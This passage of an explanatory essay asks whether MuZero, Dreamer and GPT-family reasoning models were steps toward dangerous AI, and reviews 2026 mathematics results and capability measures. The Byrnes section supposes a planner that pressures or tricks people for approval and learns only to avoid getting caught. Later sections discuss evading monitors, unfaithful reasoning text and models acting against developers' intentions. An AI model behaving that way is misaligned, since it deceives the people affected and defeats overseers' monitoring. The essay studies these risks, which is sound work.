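A world model is a neural network that predicts what an agent would observe after each possible action. MuZero's model is a limited version that predicts only what matters for the score. The Dreamer agents, a separate line of research, learn fuller models that can reproduce what the agent sees. They do their reinforcement learning on stretches of play that these models simulate.

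*Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) describes the third Dreamer, the first program to collect diamonds in the video game Minecraft from scratch without human data. The game generates a new world each time, and experienced players need about 20 minutes to find a diamond. The researchers didn't adjust any of Dreamer's settings for Minecraft, and every agent they trained there found diamonds within 100 million steps.

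Dreamer 4 learned to play Minecraft without interacting with the game during training. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) trained it on 2,541 hours of recorded human play. It first learned to predict the video, then to imitate the players' actions and predict rewards, and finally practised inside its own model of the game. In 1,000 test games of an hour each, it made an iron pickaxe 29% of the time and found diamonds 0.7% of the time. An agent built from Gemma 3, a general model trained on text and images, made the pickaxe in 11% of games after learning to imitate the same players.

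Dreamer 4 got diamonds in only seven games out of 1,000, but how it learned matters more for the question of danger. It didn't need unlimited practice in the real game or many recorded actions. Its model predicted the effects of actions nearly as well with mouse and keyboard data for 100 of the 2,541 hours as with data for all of them. Hafner and colleagues suggest that later models could learn about the world from ordinary web videos, which rarely come with a record of what anyone pressed. That would start to remove another of MuZero's limits, which is that it modeled nothing outside the game.

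Dreamer 4 had other limits. The researchers chose 20 tasks and their rewards, and during the tests they guided the agent through a fixed sequence of those tasks, so people supplied the overall plan. The world model keeps only 9.6 seconds of context, and items in the player's inventory sometimes change for no reason. Dreamer 4 also acts directly from what it has learned, without a MuZero-style search before each move. It therefore lacks the property that had most impressed Yudkowsky, the ability to improve with more thinking time.

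### Companies built on learning from experience

David Silver, who led the AlphaGo work and was a senior author of the MuZero paper, wants to take the approach much further. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) predict that a new generation of agents will become superhuman by learning mostly from their own experience instead of from human data. Silver left DeepMind and founded Ineffable Intelligence in London to build such agents. Kahn (2026) reports in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* that the company raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a valuation of $5 billion, and aims to reach superintelligence through reinforcement learning. Huang and Lin work for Sequoia, which invested in the company. In *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, they describe the plan as a "superlearner" that discovers all knowledge for itself, with no pretraining. Sovereign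 AI (2026), a British government fund, has also invested, and Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AlphaGo's David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud* that Google will supply the computing infrastructure.

Richard Sutton, Silver's co-author and a founder of modern reinforcement learning, started a company called Oak Lab in July 2026. *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* (Constantin, 2026) describes the company's goal as an agent that keeps learning as it runs, on about 20 watts, the power of a human brain. Sutton doubts that a simulator can ever be good enough. The summary of his interview in Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again* calls this the "big world hypothesis", the idea that the world is so much more complex than any agent or simulator that an agent has to keep correcting its approximations. If he is right, an agent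 that learned everything inside a fixed world model would go wrong outside that model.

Investment on this scale is evidence of what investors expect, but only weak evidence that the method will work outside games. It does weaken the idea that this research is neglected. A breakthrough from Ineffable would come from a company with a billion dollars and a famous founder, which is closer to the scenario Christiano described than to the one Yudkowsky feared.

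### Byrnes's argument that this is the dangerous route

Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher at the Astera Institute, has made the most developed case that the danger lies in this direction. In *The Man Who Might SOLVE AI Alignment*, Shapira summarises Byrnes's view that language models will stop improving before they become truly dangerous, and that the real threat will come from "brain-like AGI" based on actor-critic reinforcement learning. In an actor-critic system, one part chooses actions and another estimates how well things will turn out, much like MuZero's policy and value. According to Shapira, Byrnes puts the probability of doom at 90%.

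Byrnes doesn't think MuZero is brain-like AGI, which he calls "yet-to-be-invented" in *Foom & Doom 2*. He says the safety profile of brain-like AGI will be closer to MuZero's than to a language model's, but not exactly like either. *Foom & Doom 1* defends a version of the old scenario in which a small team, using very little compute, goes from an unimpressive system to superintelligence within months or less.

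In his reply to Silver and Sutton, who are building such systems, *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, he agrees that powerful future AI may resemble MuZero more than it resembles a language model. But he strongly disagrees that anyone knows, even in outline, how to make such AI follow instructions or care about human welfare.

MuZero picks whatever it predicts will score best, and in Go the only way to score is to win. If a planner's model of the world included people, and its reward were their approval, the best-scoring plan might be to pressure or trick them into giving it. One answer is that the system will form its habits while it is still too weak to pressure anyone, and that people will correct its early attempts. That may work, but the system could also learn only to avoid getting caught.

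Byrnes's forecast is harder to assess than his warning. Critics ask why nobody has found this more powerful method already, given how much money it would make. Byrnes concedes that sudden breakthroughs are rare when the potential profits are very large, but he points to exceptions, such as the long delay before anyone put wheels on suitcases. Language models have kept improving, which is evidence against the plateau he expects, though it could still come. Developers now also use reinforcement learning on language models, so the two routes are less separate than they must be for his argument to hold.

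### MuZero on each of the three claims

MuZero was not an immediate danger. Someone who stole it would have had a program that played games very well. They could have retrained it to plan something harmful, but only after building a simulator of the harmful task and a way to score it, which would have been most of the work.

Whether MuZero was dangerous when scaled depends on what counts as the same method. If the method includes the games, it wasn't, because more compute improved its play at Go but soon brought little improvement in Atari. If the method is only the learning procedure, MuZero looks more like the AIXI approximation, since the procedure would apply to any environment with observations, actions and rewards. But to become dangerous, it would need an environment containing people and computers, a reward for doing something there, and a way to learn when rewards are as rare as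 in Montezuma's Revenge. These would be additions to MuZero, and nobody has shown that compute alone would supply them.

The strongest argument that MuZero was a step toward dangerous AI is that a later, dangerous system might plan with a learned model of its environment, as MuZero did. A system that gained power against its operators' wishes would need some way to foresee the results of its actions. It is less clear that MuZero in particular made much difference. Schrittwieser and colleagues name a 2017 program called the value prediction network as perhaps its closest precursor, and the Dreamer agents grew out of separate work already under way when MuZero appeared. Without MuZero, planning with learned models would probably have arrived a little later.

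## Was GPT a step toward dangerous AI?

MuZero could plan, but only in the games it was trained on. GPT-3, which OpenAI announced in May 2020, had learned something about almost every subject people write about, but nobody had designed it to plan or pursue goals. That was still true in 2021, when Yudkowsky and his sceptical questioner agreed that a bigger GPT-3 would not end the world. OpenAI added a great deal to GPT-3 after that.

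### How a GPT predicts text

A GPT works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. GPT-3's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens. Given some text, the network assigns every token a probability of coming next. Software picks a token, usually at random in proportion to the probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and runs the network again. A long answer takes hundreds of these steps.

Pretraining uses existing text, so the developers know which token came next. The model's penalty is −log₂(p) bits, where p is the probability it gave to that token. Suppose the text is "She put the juice in the freezer and it", and the next token is "froze". A model that gave "froze" a probability of 1/8 has a penalty of 3 bits, and one that gave it 1/2 has a penalty of 1 bit. Training adjusts the weights to reduce such penalties.

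This procedure doesn't reward the model for what happens after it writes. The correct answer is fixed in advance, so the model can't lower its penalty by influencing anyone. People thought GPT-3 was harmless mainly because they saw a model trained this way as an imitator with no goal of its own. This argument has a weakness, because people who write usually want something, and predicting their words well requires keeping track of what they want. A good enough imitator therefore has to represent other people's plans, even if it has no plans itself.

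### The scaling hypothesis

Others thought that prediction could lead much further. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Gwern argued that intelligence might need only simple networks trained on varied data with far more compute. The essay also described what a model has to learn as its predictions improve. A model that guesses at random has an error of 8 bits per character. Learning how common each letter is reduces the error to about 5 bits, and learning to spell reduces it to 3 or 4. At around 2 bits, the model's sentences start to make sense. The error for people is about 0.7 bits.

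The later improvements in prediction are small but reflect harder skills, which Gwern summarized as "The last bits are deepest." A model that always chooses correctly between "he" and "she" gains less than 0.02 bits per character over one that guesses, and a model that remembers whether someone in a story is dead gains even less. By then the model has already learned the easy patterns. It still trails people in understanding cause and effect, in common sense, and in working out what a dozen scheming dinner guests believe about one another.

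Gwern had long found the argument logically sound but unconvincing, since AIXI is also intelligent in theory but can't be computed. Learning to reason from text might take more text than exists, or the model might keep absorbing facts without its understanding getting any deeper. GPT-3 changed Gwern's mind. It was 117 times larger than GPT-2 but had much the same simple design, and it could pick up a new task from a few examples in its input, although nobody had specifically trained it to do so. Even so, Gwern admitted that nobody could say which abilities the next improvement would bring. The hypothesis gave good reason to think that a perfect predictor would have to understand the world, but it was much weaker on how close to perfect anybody would get.

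Gwern also wondered whether GPT-3 would start a race to build a huge text model into a MuZero-like agent that learned and planned across thousands of tasks, such as coding. An editor's note from October 2025 reads, "Roughly, yes."

### Could rearranged text become science?

In late 2021 Ngo and Yudkowsky debated in writing how far abilities like GPT-3's could go. Yudkowsky granted that GPT-3 was some evidence of AI advancing faster than he had expected. But he compared its output to papers from academic "publication factories", which rearrange scientific sentences into plausible new paragraphs. He argued that the people in these factories understand more than GPT-3 did, and their papers still don't advance science.

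Ngo wanted an experiment whose result he and Yudkowsky would predict differently. He suggested giving people an economics textbook for a month, then asking them and GPT-3 what inflation is, or what happens to a price when supply increases. Yudkowsky objected that GPT-3 hadn't learned from a textbook. He said that in a fair comparison, the person would read 1,000 Reddit arguments about inflation and practise writing similar ones, with somebody telling them whether these sounded real. He also didn't think the outcome would matter much, because he considered being superhuman at remixing sentences about economics even less relevant to scientific talent than a calculator's perfect arithmetic.

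Ngo imagined a future GPT that could hold its own in a debate with an economics professor. Yudkowsky asked whether it would be repeating points from the internet or making good points that no professor had ever made. Ngo chose repeating points, because he wasn't sure that most professors had made such original points themselves. Yudkowsky replied that the model could then do this without being able to do science, like a person with a very good memory and a little talent for paraphrase who had read the argument the day before.

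Ngo pointed out that Yudkowsky's view was getting hard to test. It was even compatible with a narrow AI publishing well-reviewed papers, since he didn't trust the reviewers. Yudkowsky then recalled that three MIT students had already fooled scientific journals with machine-generated nonsense. Ngo's complaint was fair, because little could count against a view that still fits when an AI gives good exam answers, debates well and gets good reviews. But Yudkowsky's question about *new* points suggested a test for any field where people can establish that a result is new and correct without relying on a reviewer's impression.

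They also disagreed about what discovery requires. Ngo described two pictures of how scientists make discoveries. In the first, they deliberately pursue and test hypotheses. In the second, their insights come from pattern-matching that has little to do with the insights' consequences. Yudkowsky was sure the first was right. If so, an AI that made discoveries across unfamiliar fields would be something like an agent. He asked why a system that powerful wouldn't also notice that the world contains humans. If the second picture is right, a GPT could make discoveries and remain as passive as a calculator.

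Yudkowsky was pretty sure that GPT-4 wouldn't produce correct science papers. For a GPT-5 with the same design and more training, his answer was still "largely 'nope'". He was less certain about whether people might find some way to get such papers out of shallow methods within five years. He couldn't absolutely rule it out, but if it happened, he would suspect that the system had learned something deep along the way. Ngo predicted that shallow thinking, with some new techniques, would be enough for mathematics, as it was for Go. Yudkowsky agreed that mathematics was probably shallower than science, but noted that AI had mastered Go but not mathematics.

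### From predicting text to working on tasks

OpenAI's first big addition was human feedback. People compare several answers to the same request, a second network learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and reinforcement learning makes the GPT more likely to write answers that this network scores highly. The resulting assistant answers questions, whereas the original model might have continued a question with more questions. This training also weakens the simple argument for harmlessness, because the model is now rewarded for how people are likely to react to its words.

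The next and larger change was a move to reinforcement learning, which the philosopher Toby Ord describes in Oxford AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025). Much of the progress from GPT-1 to GPT-4 came from increasing pretraining by a factor of about a million. GPT-4.5 added another factor of 10, and OpenAI quietly retired it. By then developers had turned to reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a machine can check. The model writes out its working, called a chain of thought, before it answers. If the answer is right, training makes that chain more likely. Over many problems, this strengthens habits that tend to lead to right answers, such as checking a step or giving up on a bad approach. OpenAI's o1, o3 and GPT-5 are reasoning models of this kind.

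A reasoning model can also use more time. Every token it writes becomes part of its input, so a longer chain of reasoning lets it do more calculation and store intermediate results. The Decoder reported that an experimental OpenAI model scored 35 out of 42 on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad problems, enough for a gold medal. Hsu, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that toward the end of the work they had increased the thinking time from minutes to hours, and that the gains were surprising.

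Tools turned the models into agents. Software around the model runs any commands in its output and adds the results to the text, and the model continues from there. It can write a program, run it, read the error message and try again. The model still predicts one token at a time, but its output can now have effects outside the text. According to Ord, the evaluation nonprofit METR let o3 use about 16 million tokens per task. o3 succeeded half the time on tasks that take people about an hour and a half.

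### What longer thinking gains and costs

OpenAI announced o1 with two charts of its scores on AIME, a competition exam for strong American high-school students. Ord compared the charts and found that 100 times as much thinking raised the score from roughly 20% to 80%, while 100 times as much reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. He estimates that reinforcement learning would have to increase 10,000-fold to match the gain from thinking.

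A company pays for training once, but it pays for thinking every time somebody uses the model. Ord found that most of the improvement in the first reasoning models came from much longer chains of thought, about 30 times longer in one example. An answer that uses 30 times as many tokens costs roughly 30 times as much.

Reinforcement learning takes a lot of compute because a model learns so little from each token it generates. Ord estimates that late in pretraining, a model can learn about 3 bits from each token. In reinforcement learning, the model must finish a whole chain of reasoning before it is marked right or wrong, which provides at most 1 bit. For a chain of 10,000 tokens, that is 0.0001 bits per token, or 30,000 times less than in pretraining. For tasks that take a million tokens, it is about 3 million times less. These figures are limits on what a model could learn, and Ord acknowledges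 that one bit about whether a plan worked may be more useful than many bits about the wording of an online comment. He still expected reinforcement learning to produce depth in the chosen subjects without the breadth that pretraining had given, as it had in DeepMind's game-playing programs.

In October 2025 Ord thought that cheap gains from reinforcement learning were nearly over. The mathematics of 2026 fits his view about depth, since machines can check answers in mathematics. His worry about cost looks less serious. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presents ten results on long-standing open problems, all found by an internal version of the company's Astra model, and puts the total price of the necessary tokens at about $2,000. That figure leaves out training and, presumably, failed attempts. Zvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major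 Open Mathematics Problems* reports that Noam Brown of OpenAI said the company had tried other major problems without success. But even if the true price were a hundred times higher, it would be small compared with the cost of employing mathematicians for the years they had spent on the same problems.

### How much of this resembles MuZero?

In a 2021 dialogue with Yudkowsky, Ngo observed that it was hard to give neural networks more compute while they were running. Yudkowsky replied that if a design has trouble using more compute, people are likely to invent a better version, plausibly before general intelligence becomes practical. People did invent a better version, as he predicted, but it turned out to be a GPT.

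| | MuZero | GPT-3 | Reasoning models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learns from | Its own games | Human text | Human text, then its own attempts at tasks |
| Reward | Game score | None | Human preferences and checked results |
| Use of extra time | Searches more moves | None built in | Writes longer reasoning and tries again |
| Way of looking ahead | Tree search in a separate learned model | None built in | Usually reasoning in text |
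| Knowledge of people | None | From text | From text |

Reasoning models, like MuZero, are trained by reward and can improve with more time, but they usually lack its explicit search. A reasoning model may write "if I try this, then that fails", which partly substitutes for search, but nothing ensures that it examines the alternatives or tracks how well each one turns out. Its information about the consequences of actions is stored in the same weights that produce its sentences.

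In one respect, the newer reasoning models are more worrying than MuZero. They start out having learned much of what people have written about companies, governments, computers and one another, which gives them a good part of what Carlsmith calls strategic awareness.

### Mathematics as a test of originality

An argument can imitate the style of a proof without being correct, so mathematics is close to the test that Ngo and Yudkowsky couldn't agree on. OpenAI's models passed it three times in 2026, on problems that specialists considered major.

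The first was a question Paul Erdős asked in 1946: if you place n points on a plane, how many pairs can be exactly one unit apart? A line of points gives n − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives about 2n. Erdős found a way to scale the grid that does slightly better, and conjectured that nothing could do much better. On May 20, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its models had disproved the conjecture. For infinitely many values of n, the model's arrangements have at least n^(1+δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed positive number, so they eventually have far more pairs than Erdős's grid. The mathematician Will Sawin then showed that δ can be 0.014.

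Erdős's grid corresponds to numbers of the form a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. The model replaced these with more complicated number systems that have richer symmetries, and used existing theorems to show that suitable systems exist. In Alon, Bloom, Gowers and colleagues' *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026), Thomas Bloom calls this a natural, though highly non-trivial, generalisation of Erdős's approach. He thinks people missed it because the same person had to work seriously on the problem, try to prove Erdős wrong, believe that other number systems were worth the effort, and know the relevant number theory. The model could keep working on the problem for a very long time and had very broad knowledge of mathematics. Mathematicians quickly simplified the argument and, according to Quanta Magazine (2026), substantially improved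 on the result within weeks.

In a sense this was rearrangement, since the parts already existed. But much of human mathematics also consists of noticing that a tool from one field solves a problem in another, and Noga Alon observes in the same paper that many excellent researchers had tried this problem and failed. Timothy Gowers at first thought the model had proved the conjecture, and he spent an evening wondering whether it might soon be all over for mathematicians. He was relieved to learn that it had found a counterexample, because he could imagine a machine reaching one by trying lots of things and getting lucky, while a proof seemed to require a major new idea.

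That relief lasted less than five months. On October 6 OpenAI released 372 results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimisation problems even slightly beating the standard approximation methods is intractable in general. The proof came with a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) quotes his wife, Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked toward a proof for as long as he had known her. She found the paper so badly written that nobody could read it without AI help, with irrelevant citations and scattered key claims. She also said that it "invents a completely new bizarre code", meaning a way of encoding information that the argument depends on, and that her field didn't already use this code. This is much harder to describe as paraphrase, and if anything the model was worse at imitating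 scholarly prose than at the mathematics.

In December an OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. A four-dimensional sphere is the higher-dimensional counterpart of the surface of a ball. The conjecture held that any space that matches this sphere continuously also matches it smoothly. The model constructed an "exotic" sphere that doesn't, and one counterexample is enough. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) explains that Lean, a proof checker, accepted the proof, which works by counting objects called monopoles. Originality varied even within this release. The model also found a second route, which Morrison (2026), in *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!*, recognised as following a programme that Morrison had helped to develop as a research mathematician.

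OpenAI has published only some details about the models. For the May result, it released the proof, an abridged chain of thought and a chart of how often its models succeed with different amounts of thinking. It described the model as a general-purpose reasoning model that wasn't trained specifically for mathematics or equipped to search through proof strategies. The announcement doesn't give the model's size, training data or compute. The Decoder reported that critics had already complained about similar omissions after the Olympiad result. The December papers came from an internal model that OpenAI didn't name. The connection to GPT is clearest for Astra, which OpenAI released in September as GPT-6 Astra, according to Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026). The missing details make it hard to tell how much pretraining, reinforcement learning and longer thinking each contributed to the results,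 though they don't affect whether the theorems are true.

Ngo's prediction has held up well. Mathematics did resemble Go, in that a program can check success and so provide a clean reward, and it did take new techniques. Yudkowsky's narrower prediction, about a GPT-5 that was just GPT-3 with more layers and training, is untested because nobody built that model. He doubted that anyone would get correct and original papers from such methods within five years, and he was wrong about mathematics. He may still be right about sciences that depend on slow and expensive experiments, where he thought the lack of data would be hard to overcome. He cared most about whether the models succeeded through a huge amount of shallow thinking or by learning something deeper, and we can't tell that from the proofs.

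### The text predictor and the family it became

Considered only as a text predictor, GPT-3 was not an immediate danger. It could produce large amounts of convincing nonsense, but it is hard to name a step toward mass death that this would have made much easier.

More pretraining alone might have made GPT dangerous through misuse, but it seems unlikely to have given GPT aims of its own. A December 2023 essay, *Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment*, argued that developers could make language models 1,000 times larger with the training methods of the time without the models developing such aims. That still seems reasonable for pure prediction, which gives a model nothing to gain by acting. But if Gwern was right about the last bits, a near-perfect predictor of expert writing could answer questions as well as the experts, including experts on weapons, and the person asking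 would supply the goal. Developers changed their training methods before anyone found out how capable prediction alone could make a model.

There is a strong case that GPT contributed to a later system by providing broad knowledge of the world in a form that other training can build on. An agent would need this knowledge because reinforcement learning needs some successes to reinforce. MuZero scored zero in Montezuma's Revenge because it hardly ever stumbled on a reward, whereas a pretrained model already succeeds at some fraction of real tasks. It is less clear that a substitute would have taken long to appear without GPT, but Gwern thought in 2020 that Google and DeepMind had the money and hardware for a GPT-3 and lacked only the belief that scaling would work.

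The theorems proved by the later GPT models remove an old reason for dismissing the possibility that such models could be dangerous, which was that they could only repeat what people had already written. The theorems don't make the models a present danger, since proving things about spheres doesn't help anyone kill people. Only direct tests of harmful abilities could settle whether the models are dangerous now.

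The claim that a model would become dangerous when scaled up is much more serious now than it was for GPT-3 or MuZero. The 2023 essay argued that language models were safe because they were limited, and would not produce "stellar scientific discoveries". A change in method that removed this limit would also remove the safety, perhaps while everyone still thought of the system as just a language model. Reinforcement learning on reasoning looks a lot like such a change, so by the essay's own logic its reassurance no longer holds. One commenter replied that language-model agents might become very powerful while doing all their serious planning in text that people could read, and put the chance of AI automating research in this way at around 15%. Another thought it much more likely. Planning in text would make the models easier to supervise than a planner like MuZero, whose hidden states people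 can't read. But this helps only if the text faithfully records what drives the answer, and rewarding correct answers doesn't ensure that.

GPT contributed a method that has already spread beyond OpenAI. In November the mathematician Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a question about prime numbers open since 1859. The title of Aaronson's *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) plays on a dismissive name for language models that dates from 2021, the year of Yudkowsky's chat.

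## How can one tell whether a model family will keep improving?

The claim that a model family would become dangerous when scaled is a forecast, so it needs evidence about the family's trend as well as its latest model's abilities. For language models, researchers mostly track pretraining loss, a capability index and a time horizon. From 2023 to 2025, OpenAI's pretraining loss barely moved while the other two measures rose quickly, so whether a family seems to be improving can depend on which measure someone uses.

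### Pretraining loss

Pretraining loss is a language model's average penalty per token on text it hasn't seen, measured before any reinforcement learning. Some researchers prefer perplexity, which expresses the same information differently. A loss of 1 bit is a perplexity of 2, meaning the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens, and a loss of 3 bits is a perplexity of 8.

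Developers rarely publish their models' pretraining losses. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist released the company's figures for 13 models, going back to GPT-3.5, in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). He argued that most methods in modern AI only harness the intelligence that comes from training a good predictor. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), written for METR, fitted two straight lines to the figures. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) welcomed the figures as rare evidence from inside a closed laboratory that pretraining still has room to improve.

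A model family's loss can stay nearly flat while its models keep improving. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that there was little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. In those years OpenAI introduced reasoning models and reached gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad. Anyone who tracked only loss would have thought at the end of 2025 that the GPT family had stalled.

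Loss has other weaknesses. OpenAI measured it on a small sample of its own code, so the figures are little direct evidence about other subjects, such as biology. Toby Ord worried that the shape of the curve might be an artefact of the measurement. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI also changed how it divides text into tokens, and Mowshowitz notes a concern that the figures may not correct for this. The change matters because loss is an average per token. Suppose two models predict a sentence equally well, each with a total penalty of 12 bits. If one divides the sentence into 10 tokens and the other into 15, their losses are 1.2 and 0.8 bits per token.

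Even a perfect measurement of loss wouldn't show what a model can do. Yudkowsky responded to OpenAI's chart by writing that "not one soul upon the Earth" had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss. In 2020, Gwern had already acknowledged the same about GPT-3's successors.

### The capability index

One can also test the finished model, but a test stops measuring improvement once scores approach the maximum. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which random guessing scores 25%, GPT-2 scored 32%, GPT-3 44%, GPT-4 86% and GPT-4.1 90%, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model that answers correctly can't score much above 93%. Scores therefore rose slowly after GPT-4 because of the exam's limit, and companies have stopped reporting their results on it.

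The research group Epoch AI gets around this by combining nearly 40 tests into one index. It assumes that a model's score on a test depends on the gap between the model's ability and the test's difficulty:

score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a × (ability − difficulty)))

This is a logistic curve, which is shaped like a flattened S. When ability equals difficulty, the score is 50%. The number a describes how sharply the test separates slightly weaker models from slightly stronger ones. Here is a case with invented numbers, in which a is 1 for both tests:

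| | Easier test (difficulty 0) | Harder test (difficulty 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Model A (ability 2) | 88% | 27% |
| Model B (ability −1) | 27% | 2% |

Model A leads by 61 percentage points on the easier test and by 25 on the harder one, yet the formula puts the models 3 units apart both times. Nobody knows the abilities or difficulties in advance, so Epoch AI searches for the values that best fit all the scores together. This lets it compare two models that were never given the same test, as long as other models' scores link their tests. It then rescales the result so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic, scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

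The scores are imprecise. Epoch AI gave GPT-5.2 a score of 152, with a plausible range of 149 to 157, and Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154, with a range of 152 to 158. The ranges overlap too much to say which model is better.

A single score also doesn't show where an improvement came from. A model could gain ten points by getting better at mathematics without becoming more useful to someone making a weapon. Another could gain only two points but improve at exactly the step that person was stuck on. The index also works only for models that can take the tests, which excludes the original MuZero because it can't process written questions.

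### The time horizon

METR's measure has the advantage of being in hours. METR finds out how long skilled people take on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and gives the same tasks to a model. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, that the model completes in half of its attempts. The method resembles the index's but uses human working time instead of test difficulty.

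Suppose a model succeeds at 88% of 15-minute tasks, 73% of one-hour tasks, 50% of four-hour tasks and 27% of 16-hour tasks. Its horizon is four hours at a 50% success rate, but only about 35 minutes at 80%. The difference is at least as large for real models. In February 2026 METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at 14 and a half hours for a 50% success rate and just over one hour for 80%. Which figure matters depends on the job. A 50% success rate may be enough for a hacker who can try again after each failure, though it would be useless for running a payroll.

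A four-hour horizon means that the model can do about half of the test tasks that take a person four hours, and those tasks come with clear instructions and a way to check the result. It doesn't mean that the model works for four hours or that it can replace a person for a morning.

This measure is also becoming less reliable. METR (2026) noted in its February progress report that most of the tasks behind the original calculation took people eight hours or less. Once a model succeeds at nearly all of them, its estimated horizon depends heavily on a few long tasks and on the assumed shape of the curve. METR had already moved to a larger set of tasks in January and re-estimated 14 of the 33 previously measured models. It reported that the new estimates mostly fell within the old margins of error, so the trend wasn't an accident of its original choice of tasks.

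But longer tasks take a long time to produce, because somebody has to spend days or weeks doing each one to find out how long it takes. In November 2026 METR published another update, on publicly available models. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that the abilities most relevant to AI research were improving quickly and getting harder to measure. The faster models improve, the sooner they can do every task in a given set, which makes further improvement harder to measure.

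### Should loss set a speed limit?

Pachocki released OpenAI's figures because he wanted developers to use loss for more than research. He proposed "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, that developers would commit not to cross until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Before crossing a limit, they would have to reach a concrete milestone, such as finding a successor to today's monitors, which read a model's chain of thought. He expected further transformative abilities as log-perplexity, his measure of loss, reached about 0.68 to 0.70, but said he didn't know what they would be.

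He favors loss because it doesn't require anyone to guess which abilities to test for. If a surprising ability comes from better prediction, a limit on prediction also limits that ability, even if nobody has written a test for it. That would be an advantage over the index and the time horizon, which cover only what somebody thought to include.

Within hours, Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, raised the practical objection on LessWrong that Anthropic divides text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI does. Anthropic's models therefore have a lower loss per token and would seem closer to any fixed limit than equally good models from OpenAI. Developers could solve this by reporting the loss per character on the same text, but they would have to agree on the text and keep it out of everyone's training data.

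Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4. In his article, Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own loss curve and agreed that loss is an excellent research tool, which can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. He objected to using it as the basis for a limit, mainly because it takes no account of reinforcement learning. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, gives the figures he used, with scores from Anthropic's own version of the capability index:

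| Model | Pretraining loss | Index score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

GPT-4o, o1 and o3 are almost equally good at predicting text, but o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o on the index. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet likewise had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. A limit based only on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, though o3 was more capable. Anthropic's version of the index includes private tests, but Epoch AI's public scores show a similar pattern, with GPT-4.5 at 137 and o3 at 147.

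The table also contains some support for Pachocki. OpenAI trained both GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 without heavy use of reinforcement learning, and the better predictor of the two scored 10 points higher, so loss does seem to matter when the later training is similar. According to Faisal, Kaplan says that a model's loss usually sets a floor under its abilities but no ceiling. A safety limit needs a ceiling, because regulators and developers mostly want to know the worst a model could do.

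Kaplan's other two objections concern how companies would behave under a limit. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026), in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想*, he thinks a developer could change its training to worsen the loss figure without weakening the model, and so avoid the limit while giving up almost nothing. He also thinks a limit on pretraining would push companies to do more reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce models that act against their developers' intentions. Anthropic has evidence that flaws in its training environments contributed to some recent incidents. According to Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Anthropic also objected that laboratories could spend the waiting time finding better ways to train.

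Kaplan would track three things alongside loss: general ability after all training, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Pachocki had already asked for "other measurements", so the two men agree more than headlines about a rejected speed limit suggest. Neither proposed returning to training compute as the main measure, and Kaplan says outsiders have typically overestimated how much compute Claude models used.

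The exchange suggests that falling loss is good evidence that a model family is still improving, but that flat loss is weak evidence that it has stopped. The developer may be improving the model at a later stage of training.

### Has progress sped up?

Epoch AI has found a change of pace in the public data several times. In one analysis, it estimated that the best score on its index had grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before, and that growth in METR's time horizon had sped up by 40% in October 2024. In another, it found that the best reasoning models had gained 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 for models without reasoning. OpenAI released its first reasoning models in September 2024, so if the index really sped up in April, reasoning can't be the whole explanation.

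Trying enough curves makes it easy to find an acceleration, since a more flexible curve will always fit past data at least as well as a straight line. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) applies a stricter test to eight types of curve, from a straight line to one that reaches infinity at a finite date. The researchers fitted each curve to the early data only, checked how well it predicted the next six months, then added one more data point and repeated the process. A curve that is merely flexible predicts badly because it follows random bumps in the earlier data.

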